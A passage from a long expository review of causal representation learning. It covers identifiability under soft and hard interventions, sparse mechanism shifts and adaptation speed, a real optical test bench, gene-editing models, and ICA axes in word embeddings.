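Other theorems allow links between variables within a single moment and use interventions to compensate. Squires and colleagues (2023) studied linear mixing, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) studied general smooth and invertible mixing, and Varıcı and colleagues (2025) studied both. The table draws on a comparison in Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. It also draws on reviews of earlier work in Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, and Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), *Block Disentanglement in CRL*. In the table, each intervention targets one variable, and a variable's ancestors are its direct and indirect causes.

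| Study | Mixing | Interventions on each variable | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear, with linear mechanisms | One soft | Each variable mixed with its ancestors, and which variables are ancestors of which |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Linear | One soft | The same |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Linear | One hard | Each variable separately, and the whole graph |
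| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | Two different hard ones, in matched pairs | Each variable separately, apart from stretching |
| Varıcı and colleagues | General | Two different hard ones, plus undisturbed data | The same |

The hard interventions in these theorems cut a variable off from its causes but let it keep varying at random.

We can see why the kind of intervention matters by returning to the outdoor temperature z₁ and the shed temperature z₂ = 0.9z₁ + n₂, this time with Gaussian noise of variance one. As in nonlinear ICA, the learner can compare the density of the observations in two situations, and the effect of the mixing function cancels. So does the mechanism for z₁, which stays the same. The difference in log density then depends only on the two mechanisms for z₂:

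| Situations compared | Difference in log density, apart from a constant |
|---|---|
| Link of 0.2 and link of 0.9 | −0.7z₁z₂ + 0.385z₁² |
| Link cut and link of 0.9 | −0.9z₁z₂ + 0.405z₁² |
| Link cut with noise variance 1, and link cut with noise variance 4 | −0.375z₂² |

Only the last comparison isolates the shed temperature, which is why the theorems for general mixing require two hard interventions on each variable. If the mixing is linear, one per variable is enough, because once the intervention cuts the link, only one weighted sum of the two temperatures, up to scale, is independent of z₁.

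After a soft intervention, the new mechanism still depends on z₁. A learner can therefore add any multiple of z₁ to z₂ and still explain the data with one changed mechanism, as we saw when the link was cut.

Indirect causes can enter in the same way. Suppose a cupboard in the shed has a temperature z₃ that depends only on z₂. A learner could use z₃ + z₁ in place of z₃, which would add a link from the outdoor temperature. With one soft intervention on each variable, the learner can't determine whether that link is real, so it learns that the outdoor temperature is an ancestor of the cupboard's, but not whether it is a direct cause.

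This limit matters for biology because, according to Ng and colleagues, common techniques such as RNA interference and the gene activation mentioned earlier are only soft interventions.

### When many mechanisms change at once

Researchers often have data from several hospitals, countries or periods without knowing which mechanisms differ between them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* what a learner can recover from such data if the mixing is general, the changes are soft, and several mechanisms may change at once.

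The learner looks for a Markov network, a graph without arrows that links two variables if they are still dependent once all the others are fixed. Normally, a link means that one variable causes the other or both directly cause a third. The learner chooses the variables that fit every situation with the fewest links. For n variables whose true network has m links, the theorem requires 2n + m + 1 situations that differ in sufficiently varied ways. The strengths of the links must change too, so heaters that only shift temperatures wouldn't be enough.

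Under these conditions, the learner recovers the network. Each learned variable is a function of one true variable and, at most, that variable's "intimate neighbors", which are the neighbors linked to all of its other neighbors.

In the earlier row of ten rooms, each room warms only the next, so the network has nine links and the theorem requires 30 situations. Each of the eight middle rooms has two neighbors that are not linked to each other, so the learner can recover those eight temperatures separately. Each end room has only one neighbor, which counts as intimate because there are no others, so the end room's temperature may stay mixed with its neighbor's.

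The result is weaker for the pendulum pictures. The light and the pendulum both affect the shadow, so all three variables are linked to one another in the Markov network, and each may stay mixed with the other two. The theorem relies on sparse links to separate variables. If ten variables were all linked to one another, a learner with the required 66 situations might still not separate any of them.

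Ng and colleagues recover more by assuming that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The second derivatives behind a Markov network are symmetric, so they can't show the direction of every arrow. Third derivatives can help. If zᵢ has no effects, it appears in only one term of the log density,

−(zᵢ − f(causes of zᵢ))²/2σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Differentiating this twice by zᵢ gives the constant −1/σ², so any further derivative is zero. A variable that does affect others, and affects them nonlinearly, also appears inside their functions, and its third derivatives are generally not zero. The learner can therefore find a variable with no effects, identify its neighbors as its direct causes, remove it, and repeat the process.

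This recovers every arrow. A variable can stay mixed only with those of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. If the rooms warm one another nonlinearly, nine of the ten temperatures can now be recovered on their own. The tenth may stay mixed with the ninth, because adding a function of the ninth temperature to the tenth requires no new link. For the pendulum pictures, the light and the angle can be recovered separately, but the shadow may still be mixed with both. The theorem requires more situations than before because third derivatives must also vary enough.

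Chen and colleagues prove that if the mixing and the mechanisms are linear and at most one noise variable is Gaussian, only as many situations as there are variables can be enough to reach the same limit. For the ten rooms, that is ten situations instead of more than 30.

### Four recordings of six speakers

Squires and colleagues showed that if each intervention targets a single variable, the number of interventions has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. A cell has thousands of genes, so this could be expensive. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that far fewer interventions are enough when mixing is linear and each intervention targets several variables, even if the learner doesn't know which ones.

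The interventions silence their targets completely, removing both the targets' noise and the influence of their causes. Suppose six people talk in front of at least six microphones, and we make four recordings. Each person is silent in two of the recordings, and no two people are silent in the same two. If Anna is silent in recordings 1 and 2, she is the only person who speaks in both recordings 3 and 4.

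Each voice reaches the microphones in fixed proportions, which form one column of the mixing matrix. From the covariance of a recording, the learner can tell which combinations of columns are present but not the columns themselves. Recordings 3 and 4 each contain three voices but share only one direction, Anna's column. The learner can find the other five columns by comparing other pairs of recordings. It can also work out which voices were silent in each recording by counting how many directions different recordings share.

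The voices can depend on one another, as they do in a conversation, and can be Gaussian, which ordinary ICA doesn't allow. The same approach can cover up to 252 speakers with ten recordings, because the number of interventions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. To recover the causal graph, the learner also needs undisturbed data at two noise levels.

Most theorems in this field assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also bound the error for a finite sample. With n samples of p observed variables, the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most proportional to

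√(r log(pn)/n),

where r is the largest number of variables active in any situation. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. An earlier guarantee by Acartürk and colleagues, for interventions on one variable at a time, shrank with the fourth root of n, so halving the error took 16 times as much. To recover the graph exactly, the weakest link has to be stronger than a multiple of √(d² log(pn)/n), where d is the number of hidden variables. If d doubles, finding links of the same strength takes about four times as much data.

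These guarantees depend on complete interventions. If Anna whispers in recording 1 instead of staying silent, her direction is still present, which changes the number of shared directions. Lee and colleagues suggest experiments that edit several genes at once as an application, but an edit that leaves a gene partly active would cause the same problem. The model also leaves out measurement noise, which would add new directions of variation to the recordings.

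### A test with light and polarizers

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Real data are a harder test, but nobody knows the true variables in most real data sets. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used data from a small optical device whose true variables are known.

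The device is a tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. The experimenters control five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of two rotating polarizing filters between the lamp and the camera. The share of light that passes through both filters depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. Setting the filters 60 degrees apart cuts the light to about a quarter of the maximum. Other sensors measure the light at several points, the current the lamp draws and the angles of the filters.

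The five inputs are the true variables, which a method must recover from the images and measurements. Recovery is possible in principle, because a neural network trained with labels could reliably predict all five inputs from new images. Gamella and colleagues set the inputs using their own causal models, which satisfied each method's assumptions. Their experiment therefore tests the assumptions about mixing, but not whether natural variables have sparse links or natural changes are sparse.

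They tested three methods, each with five random starts, and also ran each on data from a simulator that copied the device without its noise. One, the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, compares undisturbed images with images taken after an intervention on each input. They gave it 10,000 images from each of six situations. Another, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images and labels showing which input the experimenters intervened on at each step.

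| Method and measure | Ideal | Real device | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average correlation with the true inputs | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: how well learned variables predict their own input (R²) | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest score for predicting another input (R²) | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulator but failed on the real device, where its five runs produced very different graphs. Its 7.6 errors there are a poor result, because a graph of five variables has only ten pairs that could be linked. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the mixing. Its theory can be extended to noise that is simply added to the image, but in the device the lamp flickers and the filters change how strongly the noise affects the camera.

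The remaining method, by Yao and colleagues, looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the color of the light from the images and the light sensors. But it failed to recover a filter's angle from the images and the angle sensor, even though that sensor measures the angle almost directly. Only the part of the network that processed the sensor readings learned the angle. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the angle is hard to learn from images without labels, but they stress that they formed this hypothesis after seeing the result.

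Noise doesn't explain the failures of CITRIS or the method of Yao and colleagues, since neither did much better on the simulator. Gamella and colleagues suspect both wrong assumptions about mixing and difficulties in training. They searched many settings, reproduced the original artificial experiments and got help from the developers of two of the methods, so a simple programming error is unlikely. But they couldn't rule out that another network architecture or more data would have helped. They also left out a procedure that the developers of CITRIS used to choose between models, because it requires the true variables.

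The theorems describe what a perfectly fitted model would recover from unlimited data, so the results don't contradict them. But the results are a reason not to use these particular methods on more complicated systems, where researchers would have no known inputs to check the output against. None of the three methods counts links in the way Lachapelle and colleagues propose, so the experiment is not a direct test of mechanism sparsity. Gamella and colleagues argue that theory is no longer the only obstacle and that researchers should put as much effort into making the methods robust as into theory.

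Recovering a block of variables may be easier than recovering each variable in it. Acartürk and colleagues look only for the block that the interventions affect, without separating its members. They prove that soft interventions on unknown groups of variables can be enough, even if the mixing is general. The block must contain all the causes of its members, and there must be at least as many interventions as variables in the block, with sufficiently different effects. For example, interventions on a robot's joints might separate its pose from the lighting and the background, but not one joint from another. On images of a simulated robot, they report that their method retained significant information about the block even though the data violated several of the theorem's assumptions. A simulated robot is more complex than a lamp and two filters, but its images don't have the flicker and sensor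 noise that made the contrastive method fail.

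## Whether changes in the world begin at few variables

Many of the theorems about interventions assume that only one or a few mechanisms change at a time. Goyal and Bengio claim that most changes in the world are like this. They had already worked with others on a way for a learner to exploit such changes by measuring how quickly it adapts to them.

### How fast two models adapt

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, start with two observed variables, A and B, where A causes B, such as rain and an open umbrella. One model factors their joint distribution in the causal direction, as P(A)P(B | A), and the other in the reverse direction, as P(B)P(A | B). Either model can represent any joint distribution of A and B, so with enough data from one situation both fit equally well.

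Then P(A) changes, for instance when a rainy season begins, while P(B | A) stays the same. The learner has no information about what has changed. Both models receive new examples one at a time, and after each example a gradient step slightly adjusts their parameters to make that example more probable.

The correct model should adapt faster because it has fewer parameters to relearn. If A and B have N possible values each, P(A) has N − 1 free parameters and P(B | A) has N(N − 1). The correct model has to relearn only P(A). In the reversed model, both P(B) and P(A | B) change, so it has to relearn (N − 1) + N(N − 1) = N² − 1 parameters. With ten values, that is 99 parameters instead of 9. With two values, it is three instead of one, as in the earlier table of weather stations. Bengio and colleagues also prove that if a mechanism has not changed and the model had learned it correctly, the gradient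 for its parameters is zero on average, so further training should change P(B | A) little in the correct model.

The test used N = 10, with 100 random starting distributions and 100 random changes to each, for 10,000 runs. The correct model adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and later vanished, because with enough new data both models fit equally well again. A learner therefore gets more information about the causal direction from a few examples after each of many changes than from many examples after one change.

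Bengio and colleagues turned this into a learning method. The learner keeps a probability that A causes B, and raises it whenever the model with that direction predicts the new data better while adapting to it. The probability started at 0.5 and approached 1 within 500 changes. In another experiment, the learner received only two rotated mixtures of A and B, and training it to adapt quickly recovered the angle that undid the rotation. This was their only test with hidden variables, and the encoder had only one unknown parameter.

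The advantage depends on which mechanism changes. If P(B | A) changes instead of P(A), the correct model has to relearn 90 parameters and the reversed model 99, so Bengio and colleagues expected a smaller advantage.

### When the wrong direction adapts faster

The advantage can even reverse, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) show in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They point out that counting parameters is not a rigorous argument, because the usual guarantees for gradient learning don't depend on the number of parameters. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T steps of size c/√T, the expected error of the averaged parameters is at most

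(D/c + cG²)/(2√T),

where D is the squared distance from the old parameters to the ones that fit the new situation, and G is a limit on the size of the gradients. Only D differs between the two models.

The parameters here are logarithms of probabilities, shifted so that they average zero within each distribution. When P(A), the distribution of the cause, changes, it follows from Bayes' rule that the parameters of P(A | B) move by the same amount as those of P(A), for every value of B. The reversed model has N such sets of parameters, so its D is N times the correct model's D plus the distance that P(B) moves, which makes it at least N times as large.

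Le Priol and colleagues model changes to the effect as interventions that make B independent of A and give it a new distribution. The correct model then has to move P(B | A) to the new distribution separately for each of the N values of A. The reversed model has to move only P(B) to that distribution. It also has to make P(A | B) equal to P(A) for every value of B, but that distance is the same whatever the new distribution is. So if the new distribution is extreme, the correct model has to move further than the reversed model.

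The weather stations illustrate both cases. Altitude is the cause and temperature the effect. Suppose the Austrian stations get faulty thermometers that report "cold" at a fixed share of stations, whatever their altitude. The squared distances are:

| Change to the Austrian stations | Correct direction | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Altitudes become those of Switzerland | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Faulty thermometers report 70 per cent cold | 3.41 | 3.72 |
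| Faulty thermometers report 10 per cent cold | 9.98 | 5.53 |

With faulty thermometers, the correct direction is closer only if they report "cold" at between about 52 and 84 per cent of stations.

Le Priol and colleagues ran simulations with 20 values per variable. The correct model adapted much faster after changes to the cause, but the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The correct model's advantage was larger, so it still adapted faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common.

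Even this average result depends on how the experimenters draw the random distributions. The original method, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, tends to make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, so one can infer the direction from the data before anything changes. With a method that treats the two variables alike, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. The errors after changes to the effect were so large that they obscured the useful signal. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute as a third variable, and again either direction can be closer when the effect changes.

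Replacing the thermometers changes one mechanism, just as moving the stations does. Sparse changes therefore don't guarantee that the correct model adapts fastest, and a learner that relies on adaptation speed needs enough changes to causes. But a learner can still use sparsity to find the causal direction by counting the mechanisms that change. With faulty thermometers, only P(B | A) changes in the correct description, while both P(B) and P(A | B) generally change in the reversed one.

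*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proposes such a count, the Mechanism Shift Score. For a given graph, it counts the conditional distributions that change between each pair of environments and adds up the counts. With enough sparsely changing environments, the true graph has the lowest score with high probability. However, the method requires the variables to be known. If they are hidden, a count may not be enough to identify them, as with the insulated shed, where many descriptions had exactly one changed mechanism.

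The experimenters also chose what would change in the simulations, so the results show what a learner can do with sparse changes, but not how common such changes are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to verify directly that only a few true mechanisms have changed.

### Cells with edited genes

Biologists can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch chosen genes off, or turn their activity up or down, in many cells at once, and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) treats each edit as an intervention on hidden variables that represent biological processes. Its model, sVAE+, is a variational autoencoder that estimates which hidden variables each edit affects, using a prior that favors few. If every edit may affect every variable,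 the model becomes a version of the iVAE described earlier, so comparing the two tests whether assuming sparsity helps.

They used about 96,000 leukemia cells covering 212 different edits, each to one or two genes, and kept the 30 edits with the largest effects out of training. Good hidden variables should describe these held-out edits well too. To test this, they froze the network that turns hidden variables into gene activity and, for each held-out edit, refitted only the distribution of the hidden variables.

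*Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder* (Bereket and Karaletsos, 2023) ran a similar test on about 118,000 cells with 722 edits. In its model, SAMS-VAE, each edit adds an offset to the cell's hidden state, and a mask sets most entries of the offset to zero. The paper compared SAMS-VAE with a version without the mask.

| Test | With sparsity | Without sparsity | Simpler model |
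|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues: loss on new edits (lower is better) | 775.33 | 777.87 | 776.26 |
| Bereket and Karaletsos: loss on new cells (lower is better) | 1,756.27 | 1,756.57 | 1,766.10 |
| Bereket and Karaletsos: correlation of predicted and measured effects (higher is better) | 0.765 | 0.571 | 0.765 |

The simpler model is an ordinary VAE in the first row and a conditional VAE in the other two. The conditional VAE receives the edit as an input.

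In the first test, sparsity helped by much more than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1. But without sparsity, the model did worse than an ordinary VAE that had no information about the edits, so a large part of the gain came from repairing that weakness. On cells with familiar edits, the model without sparsity fitted slightly better than sVAE+. Lopez and colleagues also didn't require sparsity when they refitted the hidden variables to the new edits. The result is therefore evidence that assuming sparsity leads to more reusable variables, but not that the new edits affected only a few of them.

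The gain in the second row is only 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14. A better way of estimating each cell's natural state improved SAMS-VAE by 1.32, over four times as much. The gain in correlation looks larger, but the conditional VAE did equally well without any sparsity. These figures also come from only the best run of each model. With the older estimation method, the sparse model's correlation was 0.302, compared with 0.523 for the version without a mask.

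Bereket and Karaletsos also tested predictions for pairs of edits that appeared only separately in the training data. The versions with and without the mask often scored within one standard deviation of each other. Both versions add up the effects of separate edits, which probably explains more of their success than sparsity does.

Sparsity did make the hidden variables easier to interpret. A classifier could predict the edited gene's biological pathway from the list of hidden variables the edit affected, with 89 per cent accuracy for SAMS-VAE and 78 per cent for sVAE+.

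More recent models separate what an edit changes from what it leaves alone. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, argue that most gene activity is the same with or without an edit, and that in earlier models this shared activity obscured the sparse signal of the edit. Their model achieved the best results on a widely used benchmark, with significant gains on unseen combinations. This result supports separating the two parts, but that is a weaker assumption than that only a few variables change within the part that responds.

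Lopez and colleagues found that each edit affected several hidden variables. They suggest that an edit may start at one pathway and spread to others through feedback before the cells are measured, often hours or days later. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) deals with this by following populations of cells over time and penalising links in the part of its model that responds to edits. The penalty reduces the effects of noise and limited data, but the guarantee that the model's variables are identifiable doesn't rely on it.

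### How far an edit spreads

Counts of the genes that respond give mixed evidence. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports 96,762 significant changes in gene activity across 7,300 genes silenced one at a time in human immune cells. That is an average of about 13 changes per silenced gene, out of roughly 8,000 genes examined. But an average can hide a few genes whose silencing has very wide effects, and a significance test misses small changes.

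*Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes* instead estimates how many genes share in the total response, including small changes. By this measure, the response to silencing an essential gene is spread over many genes.

Neither count directly tests the claim about hidden variables, because genes are measured variables and one hidden process can alter hundreds of them. *CellxPert* (2026) describes a likely example, in which many different edits push cells into similar stressed or dying states. A model with a single variable for stress could represent these widespread changes sparsely. But if nearly every edit affects stress, the edits do little to help the learner separate stress from other variables, because separating them requires edits with different patterns of effects. The shared response also inflates some scores, since a model can do well by predicting the average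 response to any edit. This may partly explain why the conditional VAE did so well.

Gene editing is also a favourable case for the claim, because the experimenters chose a technique that targets one or two genes at a time. The results therefore don't show how often changes nobody designed start at few variables.

### Moving abroad and economic crises

Goyal and Bengio argue that actions such as locking a door are local, but their argument does not apply to changes such as a move to another country. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, they attribute such changes to surroundings that have not settled into a stable pattern, though they still expect most changes of any kind to have a local source.

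We can describe a move abroad as a change to one variable, the person's location. The rules that connect location to language, prices and traffic stay the same. For example, people in Japan already drove on the left before the newcomer arrived. But someone who has lived in only one country doesn't know those rules. If 50 habits depend on the country, the newcomer may have to relearn all 50, even though only one variable changed at first. A change that begins at few variables therefore doesn't guarantee fast adaptation, because the learner must also have seen those variables change before.

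An economic crisis is harder to describe this way. Some of its effects follow from existing rules, as when shops dismiss staff because sales have fallen. But banks may also tighten their lending rules, governments may change the law, and households may save a larger share of the same income. These changes affect several mechanisms, and some happen in response to others, so the mechanisms are not independent either.

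Whether a change begins at few variables also depends on which variables the model includes. Goyal and Bengio give the example of an equation in which a country's output grows by 5 per cent a year, apart from noise. The equation may fit the data for a while, but it fails when other aspects of the world change. In a model with variables for credit and confidence, the same failure might be traced to a change in one or two of them. But perhaps no small set of variables accounts for most economic crises.

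### Whether any evidence could count against the claim

If a learner may add variables freely, it can make any change look sparse, whatever the data. Suppose ten mechanisms differ between two situations. The learner can add a variable E that has a different value in each situation, and draw an arrow from E to each of the ten. Each mechanism now depends on E according to a rule that never changes, and only the value of E differs between the situations.

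People invent words to explain changes, and Goyal and Bengio treat these words as new hidden variables. Such a word can make a change sparse without explaining it, as "crisis" does if it only means "whatever was different in 2008". Without a limit on new variables, the claim that changes start at few variables can't be false.

Limiting the number of arrows is not enough, because the rules behind them can still contain many numbers. Suppose we observe 20 situations and describe each of the ten mechanisms with one number per situation, which gives 200 numbers. A variable E that merely labels the situations needs only ten arrows, but the rules behind those arrows contain all 200 numbers. If temperature is the source of the changes and each mechanism responds to it linearly, two numbers per mechanism and one temperature per situation are enough, for a total of 40.

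A real source, such as temperature, also allows predictions that can fail. In a twenty-first situation, the learner can work out the temperature from one mechanism and use it to predict the other nine. The learner can't predict anything from the label E, because E has a new value there that the learner knows nothing about. The claim that changes begin at few variables is therefore testable if the learner has to fix its variables and rules before it sees the new situations.

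The experiment with 30 new edits came close to such a test because Lopez and colleagues fixed the network that links hidden variables to genes. A stricter test would let each new edit shift only one hidden variable, then two, then three, and measure how quickly the predictions improve. If the improvement stopped after two or three variables, that would support the claim for gene edits. If it continued until most of the variables could shift, that would be evidence against the claim for those variables, though another set of variables might still do better.

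The original claim is also hard to test because it is about "most" changes, and there is no agreed list of changes to sample from. Locked doors are far more common than economic crises, but a learner may need much more help with the crises. It is therefore easier to test how often changes are sparse in a particular field, such as gene editing or robotics, than whether most changes in the world are sparse.

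## Whether the concepts behind words are independent or sparsely linked

Goyal and Bengio argue against independence using concepts that people can name, such as tables and chairs. Language has names for many thousands of concepts, and researchers can study how these concepts relate in text and in people's word associations and judgments about which things share properties.

Programs often represent each word in a text as a word vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that a program learns from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts, such as "car" and "truck", get similar vectors. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning. Common training methods compare vectors only through their inner products, which don't change if we rotate all the vectors together, so the coordinate axes are arbitrary.

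### Readable axes in word vectors

ICA is a way to choose better axes. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) treated each word as one observation and the 300 numbers in its vector as 300 recordings.

Many of the new axes had an obvious theme. Words such as "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" had high values on one axis, and words such as "cars" and "ferrari" had high values on another. Often a few axes were enough to describe a word. "Ferrari" scored high on the axes for cars and Italian things, and "kurosawa" scored high on those for film and Japanese things.

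Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran ICA separately on vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words each. They used translations only afterwards, to match the axes. Themes such as first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals recurred across the languages. Similar axes appeared in the language model BERT and in five image models.

To score how coherent the themes were, they took the top five words on an axis and added an outsider, such as "hamster" in a list of operating systems. The score rises with the outsider's distance from the five words, relative to their distances from one another. ICA scored 1.57, an older rotation method called varimax 1.26, and principal component analysis 1.13.

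The match between languages was only partial. Translating English words into five other languages with the matched axes gave a correct first answer 19 per cent of the time, or 43 per cent with vectors that other researchers had already aligned across languages. The figures were about 1 and 2 per cent for principal component analysis, and about 85 and 79 per cent for methods that learned from translated word pairs.

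This is the best evidence from language for the independence assumption, because an arbitrary rotation would not give the same themes in Hindi and Spanish. But, as with the stores' cash flows, ICA would return the least Gaussian directions even if no independent variables existed. Few words relate to ships, so on an axis for ships most words are near zero and a few have very large values, which is far from Gaussian. The recurring axes may therefore show only that languages share topics that each involve few words.

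More recent work uses ICA for this reason. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, look for non-Gaussian directions in three language models because they expect meaningful directions to respond to only a few kinds of text. They could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 with high confidence. Results vary more in newer models that turn whole texts into vectors. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports an axis with Finnish-related words for an English–Finnish translation task, but no clear theme for some other data sets.

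Independence also has an unusual meaning here. Since each observation is a word, it means that knowing how strongly a word relates to dishes gives no information about how strongly it relates to beer. It doesn't mean that dishes and beer turn up independently in kitchens.

### The dependence that ICA leaves behind

Even in this sense, the axes are not independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional vectors for 253,854 words and measured how much dependence remained. The whitening step in ICA makes all ordinary correlations zero, so they compared squared values instead:

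E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) = (1/n) Σₜ Sₜᵢ²Sₜⱼ².

Here, Sₜᵢ is the value of word t on axis i, and n is the number of words. Each axis has mean 0 and variance 1, so the measure is 1 if two axes are independent. It is above 1 if words with extreme values on one axis also tend to have extreme values on the other, and below 1 if they tend to be extreme on only one. It is 0.4 for the two uniform sources we rotated by 45 degrees earlier. A value of 1 does not prove independence, because the measure misses some kinds of dependence.

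| Top words on one axis | Top words on the other | E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins, rna | acid, hydrogen, acids | 2.32 |
| blood, organs, liver | disorder, mental, disorders | 2.12 |
| rabbi, talmud, rabbis | judah, israelites, yahweh | 1.98 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | beer, beers, ale | 1.93 |
| organization, international, organizations | actress, footballer, musician | 1.07 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | statesman, astronomer, philosopher | 0.99 |

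The high figures come from words that belong to both themes. "Ribose", a sugar in RNA, has large values on the axes for DNA and acids, and "demeter" has large values on those for Greece and goddesses. Many words contribute to the dependence. The figure for DNA and acids exceeds 1 by 1.32, and the six words that contribute most account for only about 0.07 of that excess.

The pairs with high values are among the most dependent of the 44,850 possible pairs, so they are not typical. But 1.07 is the closest value to 1 for any pair that includes the "organization" axis, so none of the other 299 axes appears to be fully independent of it.

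Oyama and colleagues also tested whether the remaining dependence reflects meaning. For each of 100 axes, they asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether it was more closely related to the axis most dependent on it or to one chosen at random from the 30 per cent least dependent on it. They gave the model the top five words on each axis. It chose the most dependent axis 69 per cent of the time and the weakly dependent one 27 per cent, and was undecided in the remaining cases. When they replaced the most dependent axis with the fifth most dependent, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 per cent.

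If the dependence were only noise, the answers should have split about evenly. ICA made these axes as independent as possible, and the remaining dependence still reflects real relationships between topics. This is direct evidence that the themes in language are not independent variables.

It is harder to tell whether the dependence is sparse. Oyama and colleagues graphed the 150 most coherent axes, keeping only the maximum spanning tree of the 11,175 possible links. This tree is the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects every axis without forming a loop. It has sensible groups, such as ships, aircraft and spacecraft. But a tree of 150 nodes always has 149 links, so it would look just as sparse if every axis depended strongly on every other.

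When they used the tree to merge the 300 axes into ten groups, similarities between the shortened vectors correlated at 0.18 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 for random groups. This shows that the strongest links contain useful information, but the others may matter too. The measure also can't distinguish direct links from indirect ones, which would require a test of conditional independence.

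### Networks of associated words

Psychologists have long studied the links between concepts by showing people a word, such as "cat", and asking for the first word that comes to mind. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2005) built a network from the answers of more than 6,000 people, linking two words if at least two people had given one in response to the other. They compared this network with Roget's thesaurus and WordNet, a database of word meanings.

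| Network | Nodes | Average number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 5,018 words | 22.0 |
| Roget's thesaurus | 29,381 words and 1,000 categories | 1.7 per word, 49.6 per category |
| WordNet | 122,005 words and 99,642 meanings | 1.6 per word, 4.0 per meaning |

In the association network, an average word is linked to only 0.44 per cent of the others, yet a path of at most five links connects any two words. Most words have few links, but a small number of hubs, such as "food", "money" and "good", have very many. The claim that each concept has few direct links may therefore be true of most concepts but false of some important ones.

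The method of collecting associations limits the number of links in advance, so these figures are weaker evidence for sparsity than they seem. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes a newer collection, Small World of Words, with 3,684,600 responses to 12,218 cue words, or about 300 per cue. If a link requires two people to give the same response, a cue can lead to at most about 150 words, or 1.2 per cent of the cue words, however many concepts are related to it. Steyvers and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the number of links leading from a word depends heavily on how many people respond and how many answers each gives.

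### Why association is not causation

An association also doesn't show that one thing causes another. *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables* (2017) contrasts "virus and death", a cause and its effect, with "salad and lettuce", which are related but have no clear causal direction. Words can be associated for many other reasons. The categories in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) include properties, locations, functions, synonyms, opposites and common phrases, and only one category is for cues that produce their associates or are produced by them.

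Word associations have a direction, but it isn't causal. In an example from *Word Embeddings Inherently Recover the Conceptual Organization of the Human Mind* (2020), 17 per cent of responses to "outer" were "space", while 7 per cent of responses to "space" were "outer". This difference reflects the familiar phrase "outer space", and neither word names a cause of the other.

Some causal links may also be missing from the network. A drought can raise the price of bread, but someone who reads "bread" will probably think of butter before drought. A network of associations could therefore be much sparser or much denser than the causal graph.

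### A model of concepts that prefers few links

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, used sparsity to explain how people organise concepts. Their program receives a list of things and their properties, such as 33 animals and 102 features like "has lungs". It groups similar things into clusters and looks for the graph S that maximises

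Σᵢ log P(fᵢ | S) − β × (number of links in S),

where fᵢ is the i-th feature. The first part is large if things that are close together in the graph tend to share features. In the second part, β is the penalty for each link. With the usual value of β = 6, adding a link is worthwhile only if it makes the features at least e⁶, or about 403, times as probable.

The program isn't given the shape of the graph in advance, but it found several familiar shapes. From people's ratings of how similar 14 colours look, it recovered the colour circle. For animals, it found a structure much like a tree, with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals. It also placed aquatic mammals near fish, and a strict tree of species couldn't show their links to both mammals and fish.

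This model is closer to Bengio's assumption than an association network is, because a missing link implies conditional independence. But its links have no arrows and represent shared features, not causes. A link between dolphins and seals means that what is true of one is often true of the other.

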